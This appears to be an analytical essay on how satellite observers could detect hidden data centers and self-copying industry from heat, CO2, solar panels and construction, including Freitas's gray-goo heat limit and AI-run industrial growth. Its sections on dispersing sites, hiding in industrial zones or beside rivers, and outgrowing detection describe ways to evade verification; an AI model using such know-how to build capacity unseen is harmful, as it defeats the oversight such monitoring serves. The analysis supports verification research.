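Suppose four plants make the same product and use the same steady amount of electricity. One buys it from the grid, one generates it with gas turbines, one with a nuclear reactor, and one with solar panels and batteries. None of them has outdoor lamps or open flames.

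Each megawatt of electricity the plant uses becomes about 1 MW of heat. Generating that electricity on site adds about another 1.7 MW of heat with simple gas turbines, if they are 37% efficient, or 2 MW with a reactor. Solar panels add little, since the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

The table shows which signal a foreign observer with satellite images but no meter data would probably detect first in a blind search. The panel areas are calculated, and the other entries are judgements based on the limits above.

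| Electricity used | Grid | On-site gas | On-site reactor | On-site solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | nothing reliable | nothing reliable | nothing reliable | 0.13 km² of panels |
| 10 MW | cooling equipment, sometimes | cooling equipment, sometimes | cooling equipment, sometimes | 1.3 km² of panels |
| 100 MW | construction and power line | construction | construction, then warm water or vapour | 13 km² of panels |
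| 1 GW | construction and power lines | construction, then CO2 | construction, then warm water or vapour | 130 km² of panels |
| 10 GW | construction and extra power stations | construction, then CO2 even in coarse images | construction, then warm water or vapour | 1,300 km² of panels |

**Grid electricity.** Koopmanschap and Barten report that 3% of American commercial buildings, with 19% of the floor space, have central chillers like those of a 1 MW data center. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-metre container with packaged air conditioners, which 43% of commercial buildings have. A government with feeder meters could detect an unrecorded 1 MW load, but a foreign observer would probably have no evidence of it.

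The equipment starts to look different at around 10 MW, because the largest cooling systems are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The 10 MW limit comes from a test of an image classifier, which missed sites of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method's true limit could be well below 10 MW.

Thermal images may help at a known site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a running data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. A cold store might do the same, so a steady temperature would be better evidence that a known data center is running than that an unknown building is a data center.

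A 100 MW plant needs its own high-voltage connection, and a 1 GW plant would be among the largest of its kind. When New Carlisle was the largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list, the fifth-largest used only 473 MW. A 10 GW plant would use a fifth of the power on a 50 GW grid, so the country would need many more power stations than the grid's other customers require.

**On-site gas.** A 10 MW gas-fired power supply emits about 4 tonnes of CO2 an hour, which is below even the lowest calculated detection limit for Tanager-1. At 100 MW it emits about 44 tonnes an hour, which the satellite might detect in good conditions but could easily miss. At 1 GW it emits 435 tonnes an hour, so one clear image of the right place should usually show a plume. At 10 GW even satellites with pixels kilometres wide should detect the CO2.

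NOx is a much less dependable sign. Catalytic cleaning would cut the emissions of 1 GW of turbines from 460–930 kg/h to about 38 kg/h, too little for Gauld and colleagues to detect.

**On-site reactor.** A reactor emits no combustion gases, but a plant using 10 MW of electricity would release 30 MW of heat, somewhat less than Khushab. A plant using 100 MW would release 300 MW of heat and need a cooling pond of about 1.1 square kilometres, if the pond worked like Chernobyl's. The pond would be warmed by an average of 9 °C, which would be obvious to anyone who examined a thermal image of the site. If the heat went into a large river instead, the buildings might be the only sign.

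**On-site solar.** Panels are the easiest power supply to see because they have to cover a lot of open ground. TransitionZero's *Solar Asset Mapper*, a global inventory made from satellite images, lists 29,793 square kilometres of solar farms with a combined capacity of 1,185 GW. That is 2.5 hectares per megawatt at peak output. Panels typically average about a fifth of their peak output over a year, so steady power takes about five times as much land:

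2.5 hectares × 5 = about 12.5 hectares per megawatt.

The area of solar panels a plant would need depends on the latitude, the weather and how tightly the panels are packed. At the published densities that *Global Renewables Watch* uses, 30 to 69 MW per square kilometre, about 5 MW of panels would cover 7 to 17 hectares. A 10 GW plant would need panels with a peak output of about 50 GW, which is more than all the solar capacity that TransitionZero detects in Spain, the country with the most in Europe.

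### What solar inventories find and miss

In principle, a global search could easily find even the 1 MW solar plant. *A global inventory of photovoltaic solar energy generating units* (Kruitwagen, Story and colleagues, 2021) used images with pixels of 1.5 and 10 metres to find 68,661 solar installations. The software found 90% of the test installations larger than 10,000 square metres (about 0.6 MW at peak), and 98.6% of its detections in that size range were correct. The panels for our 1 MW plant would cover more than 120,000 square metres.

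However, they searched only 48.4% of the world's land, the part within 7 kilometres of places where people live. They justified this by calculating that the search area included 99.9% of the capacity in one of their test sets. But they built that set from a public database of power plants, so the 99.9% figure is weak evidence about remote plants that nobody has listed.

*Global Renewables Watch* covered the whole world, using images with pixels 4.7 metres wide. Running the solar and wind models on 14 trillion pixels took 658 hours of processor time and cost between $281 and $2,014, excluding the images. Repeating a search therefore costs little once somebody has bought the images.

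The final solar model had wide coverage, but on a test set it found only 20% of the separate installations, compared with 80% of the pixels that contained panels. It may have found the big farms and missed most small ones, although the scoring may also have counted some farms as missed because the model drew their outlines wrongly. About half of the installations it reported in the test were false detections. For 2023, its estimate of world solar capacity was 574.5 GW below the official total, which includes rooftop panels.

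A more recent inventory, from TransitionZero, totals 1,246 GW at the end of 2025 (*Solar Asset Mapper detects 34.9% year-on-year surge in global installations*, 2026). Jäger-Waldau's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) puts world capacity on that date at more than 2,950 GW. The inventory therefore covers about 42% of world capacity, but much of the rest is on rooftops or at sites below its 1 MW minimum. This makes the missing 58% a poor measure of how likely the inventory is to miss a large solar farm.

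TransitionZero's *Spain's solar surge and the case for energy resilience* (2026) reports that satellites detected 46 GW of solar capacity in Spain, against about 50 GW in official figures, and attributes the gap to 9.3 GW of rooftop and other small systems. But the gap is only about 4 GW. If the official total includes the small systems, only about 41 GW is left for larger farms, and the satellite estimate is about 13% too high. If the official total excludes them, the estimate is about 8% too low. Either error is small enough for tracking a country's solar industry, but much larger than the capacity of a single farm.

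A solar farm that appears in an inventory still has to stand out from about 108,000 others. TransitionZero's *Solar Asset Mapper shines a brighter spotlight on solar growth* (2024) reports a detection error rate below 0.5% and lists car parks, greenhouses and water among the things that can look like panels. If that rate is the share of false entries, the inventory could contain up to about 540 of them.

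Comparing the detections with a list of known projects works better for larger solar farms. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that keeps lists of energy projects, searches systematically for solar projects above 20 MW. For projects of 1 to 20 MW, it relies mainly on government databases and fills some gaps from TransitionZero's inventory. So the 5 MW of panels for our 1 MW plant might be missing from the list for ordinary reasons, but it would be more suspicious if the 50 MW farm for the 10 MW plant were missing.

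Images also show little about where the electricity goes. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of French rooftop solar registers, could detect panels as small as 11 square metres in aerial photographs but could not determine whether they were connected to the grid, running independently or out of use. A large solar farm with no power line leading away from it would be easier to interpret, especially if an unexplained building stood next to it.

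### Many small sites

Dividing an industry among many sites makes each site harder to detect. A 1 GW industry split into 1,000 plants of 1 MW emits the same total heat, but a coarse sensor has to find 1,000 weak sources instead of one strong one.

The effect of dividing the industry among smaller sites depends on its power supply. If a 1 GW gas-powered plant were divided into ten, each would emit about 44 tonnes of CO2 an hour, too little to detect reliably. Solar panels would still cover about 126 square kilometres in total, and would fall below Kruitwagen and colleagues' 10,000-square-metre class only if they were spread over more than 12,600 sites. Reactors are the hardest to divide, because each site would need its own fuel, shielding and specialist staff.

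More sites also give people more chances to discover one. If each of N sites has an independent chance p of discovery in a year, the chance that somebody finds at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 1,000 sites has a 0.5% chance of being discovered in a given year, the chance that at least one is discovered is 99.3%. For the network to have a 95% chance of going undiscovered that year, each site's chance of discovery would have to be about 1 in 19,500. The sites would probably share suppliers, staff or designs, so finding one could also lead investigators to others.

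Each site also needs deliveries, repairs and a power connection. If each employed four people, 1,000 sites would have 4,000 workers, probably many times the number at a single large plant. Each site would add 1 MW to a feeder, more than four times the 0.23 MW limit.

Most of the satellite methods would miss sites as small as those of Malaysia's illegal miners, but the utility found thousands of these sites on the ground.

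### Sites in industrial areas and beside large bodies of water

A plant beside other factories is harder to detect when a sensor's pixels are too coarse to separate them. Consider a steelworks that uses 3,200 MW of fuel and whose heat output normally varies with a standard deviation of 5%, or 160 MW. If the sensor could measure only the combined heat of the steelworks and a new plant, the detection limit would be

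4.6 × 160 = about 740 MW.

An image that separated the buildings would avoid this problem, but somebody would need a reason to order it.

Nitrogen dioxide measurements near Southaven show how large ordinary variation can be. Before the turbines arrived, the highest reading in the area fell by 20%, from 4.0 to 3.2 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, between spring and summer 2024 and the same months of 2025. Gauld and colleagues point out that the average wind was about 32% stronger in 2025. Removing this background variation required measurements from before the turbines arrived, which an analyst may not have for a hidden plant.

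An industrial area also has disadvantages for a hidden plant. Neighbours, contractors and the local utility know what is normal there, and commercial satellites are more likely to have taken sharp images of it than of an empty valley.

Large bodies of water hide heat by diluting it. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that 1 GW of heat warms a flow of 16 cubic metres a second by 15 °C. For the warming to fall to 0.2 °C, which is ASTER's temperature sensitivity, that water has to mix with enough river water to make

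16 × 75 = 1,200 cubic metres a second.

If water must warm by 1 °C to stand out from natural differences, a flow of about 240 cubic metres a second is enough to hide each gigawatt of waste heat.

Three underground reactors at Krasnoyarsk, with a combined output of up to 6 GW of heat, once discharged into Russia's Yenisei, which flows there at a rate of at least several thousand cubic metres a second. Zhang and von Hippel conclude that, with perfect mixing, ASTER might not have detected the heat, and that many rivers could absorb the output of a 30 MW reactor unnoticed. Real mixing takes time and distance, so water near an outlet is usually warmer than it would be with perfect mixing.

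Our 10 GW plant with its own reactors would release 30 GW of heat. Diluting that heat until the water warms by only 0.2 °C takes about 36,000 cubic metres of water a second, more than the average flow of the Yangtze, although a sea current could carry the heat away. Such a plant has to be close to the water, which narrows the search to coasts and the banks of large rivers.

### Does waste heat rule out large hidden plants?

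A plant that uses 1 GW has to release about 1 GW as heat, however efficient it is. At a known site, this tightly limits how much power a plant can use undetected. Calculations suggest that a thermal sensor could detect a plant of about 14 MW from the heat of its roof, and one of about 1 MW from the heat of its chillers if the sensor has fine pixels.

In a blind search, the way the heat leaves matters more than how much there is. We can enlarge our imaginary plant to 1 GW and give it 500,000 square metres of insulated roof. It would need about 1,000 chillers, with tops that cover 30,000 square metres and are 10 °C warmer than the roof. In coarse pixels they would raise the average temperature by

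10 × 30,000 / 500,000 = 0.6 °C.

Heat passing through the roof would add about 0.4 °C, bringing the total rise to 1 °C. That is half the ordinary variation in temperature between roofs. Most of the gigawatt would leave in hot air that the sensor can't record, so a coarse thermal search could miss the plant.

The claim therefore fails for air-cooled plants even at 1 GW, and for plants on large rivers it may fail at several gigawatts of heat. For plants with cooling ponds, it probably holds above about 100 MW of heat. An air-cooled 1 GW plant would still be hard to hide, but mainly because of its buildings, power supply and construction.

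### Does background variation make hiding easy?

There is also good evidence that industry can go undetected. Small plants on grid power resemble ordinary buildings, and Epoch AI, which searches for data centers, has located less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, even though few owners try to hide them.

But the number of similar-looking sites falls quickly as size increases. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. The second range dates from 2023 and is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Even after adding factories with similarly steady loads, analysts could examine a few thousand sites one by one,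 but not the millions of commercial buildings that resemble a 0.1 MW site.

The gaps in Epoch AI's coverage are weaker evidence than they seem that data centers are easy to hide, because many of the missing sites are older or smaller. But the known sites can't show how many large plants have escaped notice. This uncertainty matters most in countries that publish few permits and restrict reporting.

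Background variation probably makes industry below about 10 MW easy to hide from an observer who has only satellite images. For ordinary buildings on land, it is doubtful that hiding is still easy between 10 and 100 MW, and it probably isn't above 100 MW, where construction and power lines take up a lot of ground. In a closed country, hiding may remain easy up to closer to 1 GW. A government that meters its own feeders is much better able to detect hidden industry.

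## Machinery that copies itself: heat and time before detection

A small, undetected plant may grow into a larger industry if its machines can build more machines like themselves. The industry's power use then grows with its mass and eventually passes any fixed detection limit. How long this takes depends mainly on how fast the industry doubles.

### Mass, power and doubling time

An industry of mass M that doubles in a time T adds new machinery at a rate of M × ln 2 / T. If each kilogram takes an amount of energy e to build, the industry needs a power of

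P = e × M × ln 2 / T.

Nearly all of this becomes heat. A reasonable round figure for e is 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. Making steel from ore takes about 20 MJ per kilogram, smelting aluminium takes about 50, and electronics take far more than either. With a doubling time of 30 days, the industry uses 27 watts per kilogram of machinery and reaches 100 MW at a mass of 3,700 tonnes. Above that power, construction and power lines probably make an ordinary plant on land hard to hide. Growing from one tonne to 3,700 takes almost 12 doublings, or 12 months.

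| Doubling time | Building power (watts per kg) | Mass at 100 MW (tonnes) | Time from one tonne to 100 MW | Time from 100 MW to today's world energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 800 | 125 | 7 days | 17.5 days |
| 30 days | 27 | 3,700 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 1 year | 2.2 | 45,000 | 15 years | 17.5 years |

The last column shows how much warning detection would give if nothing slowed the growth. For the fastest industry, that is less than three weeks.

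Better sensors bring detection forward by surprisingly few doublings. A sensor that could detect the industry at 10 MW instead of 100 MW would do so log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings earlier. That is more than three years if the industry doubles annually, but only about three days if it doubles daily.

Fast and slow growth also look different from above. If machinery weighs 500 kilograms per square metre of floor, the industry that doubles daily occupies 250 square metres when it reaches 100 MW. It gives off 400,000 watts per square metre, about 150 times as much as the Portsmouth enrichment plant. At the same power, the industry that doubles yearly covers 90,000 square metres and gives off about 1,100 watts per square metre. That is too little for a coarse thermal sensor to detect through the roof, so observers would probably notice the buildings first.

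The formula leaves out the energy that existing machines use for anything besides building new ones. If r is this running power per kilogram, then

P = M × (e × ln 2 / T + r).

A human body runs on about 1.4 watts per kilogram, while AI servers draw very roughly 80. With an average r of 10 watts per kilogram, the industry that doubles yearly reaches 100 MW at about 8,200 tonnes, two and a half years earlier than in the table. Running power also limits how large a slow-growing industry can get while using less than 100 MW, because 10,000 tonnes of working machinery at 10 watts per kilogram uses that much even if it has stopped growing.

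When an industry buys its steel and chips, much of the heat from making them is released at its suppliers' plants. The industry can then grow larger before its own power use reveals it, but its orders and deliveries can be traced.

### Freitas's heat limit

The first quantitative treatment of this problem, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), concerned much smaller machines. It analysed the "gray goo" scenario, in which microscopic robots feed on living things and turn them into more robots. Nobody has built such a robot. Freitas estimated that the simplest one would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed its descendants, they could turn all the world's biomass into robots in about two hours.

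Freitas argued that heat would slow self-replicating robots. He assumed that building them would release 100 MJ per kilogram, an estimate by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler for designs that make no special effort to save energy. Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, and Freitas calculated a figure of 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon for plants. At 100 MJ per kilogram and a doubling time of 100 seconds, the robots would give off 100 MW of heat when they weighed 144 kilograms in total.

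The Earth can get rid of additional heat only by warming up. In Freitas's simplified model, which ignores greenhouse gases, a warming of 4 °C lets the surface radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than usual, roughly 500 times the world's energy supply. The world's biomass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it at that power would take

5 × 10²³ joules / 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

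Freitas regarded 4 °C of warming as close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements. Robots that worked faster would run hotter and be easier to detect. He therefore concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough to mount a defence, and he recommended continuous infrared surveillance from geostationary satellites.

The 20-month estimate depends on what the 100 MJ applies to. Freitas defines it as the energy needed per kilogram of finished robot, but the calculation applies it to every kilogram of biomass. Elsewhere the paper limits the robots' final mass to 23% of the biomass, the share that is carbon. With that limit, the same power would convert the biomass in about four and a half months.

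Freitas also concedes that robots could avoid easy thermal detection by growing slowly. They would then need many years, during which direct sampling could find them and plants could partly grow back. Freitas estimates that to outpace this regrowth, the robots would have to remove at least 2 × 10¹³ kilograms of biomass a year, or 0.4% of the total. At 100 MJ per kilogram, this would release about 63 million MW, more than three times the world's energy supply. Yet spread evenly over all land, the heat would amount to 0.4 watts per square metre and warm the surface by roughly 0.02 °C, a tenth of the smallest difference that ASTER can distinguish.

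The power needed to run the robots makes this strategy harder to keep up. Freitas expects working nanorobots to need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre, or about 50 watts per kilogram at the density the paper assumes. After ten years at the slow rate, the accumulated robots would give off 10¹⁶ watts if they all kept working, enough to cause the full 4 °C of warming, so most of them would have to sit idle to stay hidden.

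Solar-powered robots would add little heat however fast they copied themselves. Freitas considers airborne ones that build themselves from carbon dioxide, and expects instruments to detect them once they block 1% of sunlight. In the fastest case, they would block nearly all of it about 3.5 hours later, after which growth would slow sharply because the robots would shade one another. The defensive robots Freitas proposes would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, so 3.5 hours is very little warning.

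### A check on the ocean-floor estimate

Freitas also considered robots that feed on methane stored in the seabed, and estimated how much heat would reveal them. The paper assumes that oceanographers could recognise an unusual temperature difference of 1 °C across the lowest 100 metres of water. Still water conducts about 0.5 watts per metre for each degree, so this difference corresponds to

0.5 × 1 / 100 = 0.005 watts per square metre,

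or about 2 trillion watts over the whole ocean floor. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, the robots would weigh just 20,000 tonnes at that point.

Our check suggests this limit is far too low. The Earth's interior sends more heat than that through the surface, 0.05 watts per square metre according to a figure Freitas gives earlier in the same paper. Emile-Geay and Madec (2009), in *Geothermal heating, diapycnal mixing and the abyssal circulation*, put the average for the seafloor at 0.086, about 17 times the supposed signal. If deep water were still, this natural heat alone would produce a temperature difference of 17 °C across 100 metres. Most of the deep ocean is within a few degrees of freezing, so something must be carrying the heat away much faster than conduction does.

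Turbulence is part of the explanation. Emile-Geay and Madec give mixing rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ square metres per second, at which turbulence carries heat about 80 to 800 times as well as still water does. A difference of 1 °C across 100 metres would then require 0.4 to 4 watts per square metre, or 150 to 1,500 trillion watts in all. The difference would take roughly 3 to 30 years to develop, compared with more than 2,000 years in still water, so robots that copy themselves in minutes would finish long before then.

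Measuring the warming of the water directly would not fix the estimate either. Johnson and Purkey (2024), in *Refined Estimates of Global Ocean Deep and Abyssal Decadal Warming Trends*, used ship and float measurements to calculate that water between about 4,000 and 6,000 metres is gaining heat at 12.9 ± 1.8 trillion watts. Even with about three decades of data, the error is almost as large as Freitas's whole signal. A concentrated source could still be detectable locally, but an evenly spread one of 2 trillion watts would probably go unnoticed.

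But an error this large changes the timing very little for fast replicators. Raising the limit 80 to 800 times adds 6 to 10 doublings, or two to three hours if the robots double every 1,000 seconds. The same error would add 6 to 10 years for an industry that doubles yearly.

### Dispersed sources and short warnings

The paper soon drew criticism on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. The programmer Hal Finney (Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*) thought the 20-month scenario made no sense, because people would notice vanishing cities long before the planet warmed by 4 °C, and robots that could not avoid notice would have no reason to grow so slowly. He also objected that Drexler's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram describes designs that don't prioritize saving energy, as a stealthy robot would need to. Freitas had calculated that the heat-limited stage would last 7 months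 for a warming limit of about 19 °C. At 10 MJ per kilogram, it would last three weeks.

In a second message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney supposed that an attacker first scatters billions of robots around the world as dust. They all then start copying at once, so no single place is hot enough to stand out. Finney calculated that the robots would take only six or seven doublings, a matter of minutes, to go from producing enough power to warm the planet by 4 °C to producing enough to bring it to the boiling point of water.

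Freitas's formula, calculated without rounding, gives about five doublings, which shortens the warning further. But temperature lags behind power. By Freitas's figures for heat capacity, the higher power would take about two weeks to warm the atmosphere by 90 °C, and almost an hour and a half to warm the biomass that much if no heat escaped. Life would therefore survive for more than ten minutes after the 4 °C threshold, but an hour or two would hardly be enough to organise a defence.

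Robert Bradbury, who had commented on Freitas's drafts, replied in the same thread (2000) that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots. Eugene Leitl objected (2000) that this assumes a clear line of sight, full coverage of the Earth's surface and robots that do not try to hide. Replying to Finney (2000), Bradbury argued that growth could not be uniform because deserts, polar regions and much of the ocean hold too little biomass. Heat would therefore concentrate in areas with more biomass. Bradbury also proposed a worldwide network to sample air and water for by-products such as nitrogen dioxide, which might reveal the robots well before warming reached 4 °C.

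A further message in the thread (2000) argues that there could still be billions of hot spots within the richer areas, and that better instruments would gain only minutes or perhaps an hour. The formula supports the time estimate. If a perfect global network could detect the robots when their combined heat was 100 MW, and they doubled every 100 seconds, they would reach 10¹⁶ watts about 45 minutes later.

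Once detected, the robots would also have to be stopped. Freitas imagined a defence of 10²¹ tiny robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney pointed out that this defence would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology, while the attackers in the paper use energy less efficiently than plants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, agreed with Finney (2000). Bradbury accepted that a precise defence might not be ready in time and suggested burning infected areas, with nuclear weapons as a last resort (2000).

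On another mailing list, Peter McCluskey (2000) objected that Freitas's heat limit applies to robots that convert all the biomass, but killing a forest takes much less energy than turning it into machinery. If the robots turned a tenth of the biomass into copies and cut up the rest, the destruction could spread about ten times as fast while releasing the same heat. Freitas described an attack in which robots multiply quietly and then switch to destruction, but did not recalculate the heat limit for it. McCluskey also noted that early detection has often failed to contain wildfires, epidemics and invasions.

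Finney's side had the better argument about machines that double in minutes, but that argument matters much less for machines that double in months, because governments would have time to investigate and respond. Slower industries can still delay detection by dispersing. A thousand sites of 10 MW each could use 10 GW, which is 6.6 doublings beyond a single site of 100 MW. At one doubling a year, that adds more than six years before detection, although each new site is another chance of discovery.

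### Robots that build factories

Recent writing on automated growth deals with ordinary robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots under AI control could at first double their number in about a year. One of its calculations divides the value of American manufacturing equipment by the sector's annual output, which gives about two years, and then allows for better management by AI. The paper suggests, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks.

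Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar initial rate from US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. A fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

Neither work addresses whether heat or power use would reveal such growth. Both describe growth in the open, and Binder's calculation covers a whole economy, from mines to chip factories. A secret version would need small copies of all these industries or have to buy what it could not make, so it would probably start with far more than one tonne of equipment. Starting from 1,000 tonnes and doubling yearly, it would pass 100 MW in five and a half years instead of 15.

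Energy supply may set a minimum doubling time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a solar-powered factory has to use energy to make its own panels. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, as is roughly true today, panels that put all their output into making more panels would double in about 8 months (12 × ln 2). Faster doubling would require better panels or another source of power.

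Forethought expects the growth rate to rise as production becomes cheaper, doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three, starting from one tonne and a doubling time of one year. If e stays at 100 MJ per kilogram, the industry passes 100 MW after 12 doublings, in 5.6 years instead of 15. The industry then doubles every 23 days, and if the acceleration continued, it would reach today's world energy supply a little over four months later.
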